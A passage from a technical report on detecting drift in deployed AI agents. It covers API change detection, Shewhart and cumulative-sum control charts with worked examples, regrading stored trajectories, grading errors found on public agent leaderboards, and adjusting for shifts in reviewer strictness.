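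None of the providers confirmed a specific change, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method also doesn't show whether a change matters for an agent's score. In one flagged case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text. The test costs about 14 cents per endpoint per year at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23 percent of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on a large gateway service returned the probabilities it needs.

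*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the output text. It uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. At temperature 0, a small change to the model can make it choose one of these tokens every time, whereas a model with one clearly preferred token would keep choosing it. To find such prompts, the researchers send many random prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. If the mix of answers to these prompts later shifts, something behind the endpoint has changed. The researchers found suitable prompts on most of the 131 endpoints they tested.

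*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly tested hosted models on about 100 short tasks, such as identifying birds and decoding ciphers, and reported daily scores for two weeks in August 2026. No model showed a steady trend, but the rankings changed from day to day. GPT-5.6 Sol led GPT-5.5 on August 17 and trailed it on August 23 and 26.

Chance alone could explain these swaps, which the researchers take as a sign that models may improve and degrade after release. The two models averaged 73 and 72 percent, and a score based on 100 tasks can have a random error of up to 4.4 points. Each model attempted each task only once per test day, and without a second run on the same day, the data can't separate ordinary spread from a real daily change.

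Cummins-Mburu and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent between March and June 2023. This is a poor example of a silent change because, as Chauvin and colleagues point out, the study openly compared different versions of the model.

### A control chart for agent scores

To monitor a frozen agent, engineers choose a fixed set of tasks they can afford to run often. They run it at the same hour every weekday, because scores may vary with the time of day. For the bug-fixing agent, the 12 uncertain tasks produce all the random variation, and running only those would cut the cost by about 70 percent. The set should still include some tasks the agent has always solved, because even one failure on them strongly suggests that something broke. The example below uses all 40 tasks.

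The engineers first collect enough runs to estimate the agent's normal score and standard deviation, here 65 and 4.3 points. They then plot each new score on a Shewhart chart, which has limits three standard deviations above and below the normal score. The limits here are 52.1 and 77.9, and the engineers investigate any score outside that range.

A Shewhart chart reacts to large, sudden changes. It judges each score separately, so a small lasting shift can go unnoticed for months. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the deviations from one run to the next. For falls in the score, the sum after run *t* is

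*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + (*μ*₀ − *y*ₜ) − *k*)

where *μ*₀ is the normal level and *y*ₜ is the new score. The allowance *k* is usually half the shift that the engineers want to detect. It makes the sum drift back towards zero while the agent is at its normal level. The engineers investigate when the sum exceeds a threshold *h*, and they keep a second sum for rises, with *μ*₀ and *y*ₜ swapped. To detect a shift of one standard deviation, they set *k* to half a standard deviation, 2.15 points, and *h* to five, or 21.5 points.

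Suppose the agent's expected score falls by one standard deviation, from 65 to 60.7, after run 6. The first six runs score 67.5, 62.5, 70, 65, 60 and 67.5, and the sum is zero at the end of them. The next ten runs go as follows:

| Run | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 62.5 | 57.5 | 65 | 60 | 55 | 62.5 | 60 | 65 | 57.5 | 60 |
| Sum for falls | 0.35 | 5.70 | 3.55 | 6.40 | 14.25 | 14.60 | 17.45 | 15.30 | 20.65 | 23.50 |

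The lowest score, 55, is well inside the Shewhart limits. The cumulative sum passes 21.5 at run 16, the tenth run after the shift.

That delay is typical. The table gives standard values for the average number of runs before each chart raises an alarm, assuming independent, normally distributed scores with a known level and spread. The first row shows the average number of runs between false alarms.

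| True shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart | Cumulative-sum chart |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

With one run every weekday, the cumulative-sum chart detects a shift of one standard deviation in about two weeks and the Shewhart chart in about nine. With one run a week, the cumulative-sum chart takes ten weeks. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for very large shifts, so engineers often use both. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Simultaneous Monitoring of Mean and Variance* (2025) reports similar detection times for more elaborate cumulative-sum charts. In its simulations, two versions with about 500 observations between false alarms detected a shift of one standard deviation after 10.2 and 10.6 observations, though the spread also shrank by a tenth.

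The bug-fixing agent's scores aren't quite normally distributed, which makes its Shewhart chart even slower to detect a shift. Only a score of 50 or 80 lies outside the limits, so the agent has to fail or pass all 12 uncertain tasks. If the shift lowers its chance of passing each of these tasks from 50 to 36 percent, the chart takes about 195 runs to detect it.

*Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) compares its cumulative-sum chart with a Shewhart chart on real records of escalator faults and repairs. The cumulative-sum chart signalled a change by the 16th observation. The Shewhart chart never signalled one, even with limits tight enough to cause a false alarm every 50 observations.

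### Setting the limits

The standard alarm times are correct only if the engineers know the agent's true average score and spread. If they estimate both from ten baseline runs, an ordinary new run falls outside the Shewhart limits 1.9 percent of the time instead of 0.27 percent. The rate drops to 0.9 percent with 20 baseline runs and 0.5 percent with 50. The engineers should also do the baseline runs over many days, or normal day-to-day variation will cause false alarms.

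An unusual first run can widen the Shewhart limits if it is included in their calculation. In the invented series with a first-run offset, the first run scored 77.5, and the next seven averaged 65 with a standard deviation of 3.5. The limits from those seven runs are 54.4 and 75.6, so the first run falls outside them. Including it raises the average to 66.6 and the standard deviation to 5.5, which moves the limits to 50.1 and 83.1 and puts the first run inside them.

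Including the first run in the baseline also makes the cumulative-sum chart detect falls sooner than rises. The bug-fixing agent's true level is still 65, but the chart's baseline is now 66.6. By a common approximation, it would take about 9 runs to detect a fall of 4.3 points and about 55 to detect an equally large rise. The engineers should therefore test the first run separately and leave it out of the baseline under a rule they set in advance. They can still show it on the chart.

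Some monitoring systems recalculate the limits from the most recent runs. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compared fixed and moving limits in simulated groups of agents that learn from each other. Fixed limits raised alarms about ordinary learning, while moving limits adjusted to a slow harmful change and mostly missed it. A frozen agent isn't supposed to learn, so fixed limits suit it better. Resetting them makes sense only after a documented change, such as a new grader.

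Teams often want a separate chart for each task category, but each added chart means more false alarms. With eight independent cumulative-sum charts, one will raise a false alarm about every 58 runs.

After an alarm, the engineers can estimate when the shift began from the last run at which the sum was zero. In the example this is run 6, so they would look for changes around run 7. The ten runs since then average 60.5, which suggests a fall of 4.5 points. The winner's curse tends to inflate such estimates, so a few fresh runs give a less biased one. If the scores of control agents on the same schedule fell too, the cause is probably something all the agents share.

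### Regrading stored trajectories

If the grader may have changed, the engineers can regrade saved trajectories, as they would when checking an odd first run. For drift, the most informative version uses the original grader and today's grader on both baseline and recent trajectories. In the example, the results might look like this:

| | Baseline trajectories | Recent trajectories |
|---|---|---|
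| Original grader | 65.0 | 64.5 |
| Today's grader | 61.0 | 60.5 |

The score appears to have fallen by 4.5 points, from 65.0 to 60.5. However, today's grader scores the baseline trajectories at 61.0, 4 points lower than before, so the agent's own results fell by only 0.5. If today's grader had still scored the baseline at 65.0, the whole drop would have come from changes in the trajectories. Regrading can't show whether the model, a website or a slow machine caused those changes, because all of these affect what the agent did during the run.

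A language-model judge needs regular checks even when nobody has changed it. Engineers can set aside 50 trajectories, regrade them with the judge every week and plot the results on a separate chart.

### Grading errors on two public leaderboards

In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) used published trajectories to check two leaderboards without running any agents. One was the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which includes results for TAU-bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent changes flight reservations for a simulated customer. HAL ran nine models both in a harness written for this benchmark and in its own general-purpose agent. On 41 of the 50 tasks, the general-purpose agent scored 13 points lower overall, which made general-purpose agents look much less accurate.

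Most of that gap came from attempts that the benchmark never graded. It grades an attempt only when it formally ends, for example when the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The general-purpose agent often sent a closing message and quit, and the stop signal never came. The benchmark graded 98 percent of the attempts in the specialised harness but only 51 percent of the general-purpose agent's attempts. HAL recorded the ungraded attempts as failures.

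When Liu graded the missing attempts under the benchmark's own rule, the general-purpose agent's success rate rose from 30 to 43 percent, and the overall gap closed. Much of the rise came from tasks that only require looking something up, where the rule passes any attempt that leaves the database unchanged, even if the agent did little. On tasks that require a change to the database, the rate rose from 28 to 33 percent, and the newly passed attempts all contained the required change. The general-purpose agent still trailed for seven of the nine models, down from eight.

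A control chart would not have exposed this error, because a grader that always skips the same half of the attempts produces stable scores. The share of graded attempts could also change suddenly, for example if a model update altered how the agent says goodbye, and this would look like a change in ability. Liu recommends publishing that share beside every score, and engineers can also plot it on its own chart.

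The second leaderboard is for the related benchmark τ²-bench, where a new release changed the grading criteria for 14 of 50 airline tasks. When Liu regraded 800 older attempts, 77 results changed, some in each direction. The models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and two models swapped places. The corrections to the tasks were deliberate, but a reader who compared one agent's regraded score with another's older score would have mistaken their effect for a difference between the agents.

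On the telecom tasks, the regrading itself was faulty. In a special test mode, the agent works without a simulated user, and the regrading program detected this mode by checking for one particular agent name. Four files came from a closely related agent with a different name, so the program rebuilt the test environment without some of the tools, and every replayed call to those tools failed. The program printed warnings but kept running, and the four scores fell by 59 to 82 points. A companion file with the expected agent name kept its original score, which is strong evidence that the name check caused the drop.

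Stored trajectories can be wrong too. TAU-bench checks an agent's result by carrying out the correct actions in the same environment, and HAL saved these grader actions in the list of the agent's own actions. Liu found grader actions in 68 percent of 2,334 airline records. On tasks with at least two required actions, replaying the stored lists reproduced the recorded result 70 percent of the time, and 92 percent after Liu removed the grader's actions.

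Before trusting a regrade, engineers should therefore run the original grader on the stored trajectories and check that it reproduces the original scores. They can then introduce the new grading code and the new task criteria one at a time, as Liu did, and read a sample of the results that changed. The program should stop if too many replayed tool calls return different results than they did in the original run.

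HAL's maintainers reproduced all three errors Liu reported, including one that double-counted the cost of some runs, and added warnings within five weeks. The archived numbers are unchanged. The audit covered only two leaderboards, so it can't show how common such errors are. But both projects publish their data and have active maintainers, and the errors still went unnoticed because the scores looked plausible.

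### When the reviewers change

Human reviewers can also cause scores to drift. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews by video. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 real interviews in 14 batches. Their rubric covered nine areas, including delays, interruptions and the structure of the conversation. The company updated the agent three times during this period, but the study still shows how to separate a change in the reviewers from a change in the agent.

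Reviewer A scored interviews in every batch. Reviewer B joined in late May, scored about half of the interviews from then on, and was much stricter. On the same batches, B's scores were lower than A's by 0.79 standard deviations of the variation between individual interviews. The raw average barely changed over the five months. After adjusting for the reviewers and smoothing the results, Zhang and Esposito estimate that the agent improved by 0.53 standard deviations, almost all of which B's stricter scoring had hidden.

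We can treat a score as the sum of the agent's level in that batch, *θ*ₜ, the reviewer's severity, *γ*ᵣ, and random error. Two reviewers who score the same batch share the same *θ*ₜ, so the average difference between their scores estimates their difference in severity. A reviewer who scores two batches has the same *γ*ᵣ in both, so the change in that reviewer's average estimates the change in the agent. Suppose reviewer A's scores average 70 in April and 74 in June, and reviewer B joins in June and averages 62. If each scores half the June interviews, the raw average falls from 70 to 68, although A's average rose by 4. If A had left when B arrived, the average would have fallen from 70 to 62, and nobody could have told whether the agent or the change of reviewer caused the fall.

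This adjustment works only if the two reviewers receive equally difficult interviews and keep the same standards over time. B's gap to A varied more across nine batches than chance would explain, from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations (*p* = 0.01). The adjustment is therefore approximate, but A's scores alone show a similar improvement. The gap also differed across the rubric. It was 1.40 standard deviations for delays and 0.13 for conversation structure, so a single correction for B would not work for every part.

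If both reviewers became more lenient at the same rate, the overlap would not reveal it. A team can check for this by mixing old recordings with new ones without telling the reviewers which are which. If the old recordings now get higher scores, the reviewers' standards have changed. The same methods work for a language-model judge if the team treats each version of the judge as a new reviewer.

### How long an evaluation stays current

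The interviewing agent's scores moved about as much between the company's updates as across them. The largest change, a rise of 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of May 21 and June 1, seven weeks after the most recent update. Zhang and Esposito could not identify the cause. Someone may have changed a setting outside the code repository, the provider may have altered the model, or the interviews may have become easier to conduct. The share of interviews for software jobs, for example, had risen from 17 to 27 percent that spring.

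They use this movement to estimate how quickly an evaluation goes out of date. *P*₀ is the variance of the estimate just after the last evaluation, which reflects its random error. Each week, unexplained movement adds a variance of *q*, so after *s* weeks the total is *P*₀ + *qs*. *D* is the size of a change that the company cares about. The evaluation reaches its limit when the standard deviation of the uncertainty equals *D*, or

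*P*₀ + *qs* = *D*², which gives *s* = (*D*² − *P*₀) / *q*

For *D*, Zhang and Esposito use 0.20 standard deviations, the largest change in the index around any of the three updates. The unexplained movement has a standard deviation of 0.086 per week, so *q* is 0.0074. Their forecasts imply a *P*₀ of about 0.003. The result is (0.04 − 0.003) / 0.0074, or about five weeks.

An evaluation becomes less reliable gradually. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, then after five weeks there is about a one in three chance that the agent's level differs from the last estimate by more than 0.20. A company that wants to be 95 percent sure that the difference is smaller than 0.20 has to evaluate again after about one week.

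The estimate is also very imprecise. With only 14 batches, the 95 percent interval for *q* gives anything from 1 to 21 weeks. The formula also assumes that the agent moves a little every week, but the overall score moved in a few steps. When Zhang and Esposito allowed for the step in late May, the estimated movement in the remaining periods between updates was zero, and with *q* at zero the formula sets no limit. The figure of five weeks therefore depends mainly on one unexplained step, and a much longer record would be needed to show how often such steps occur.
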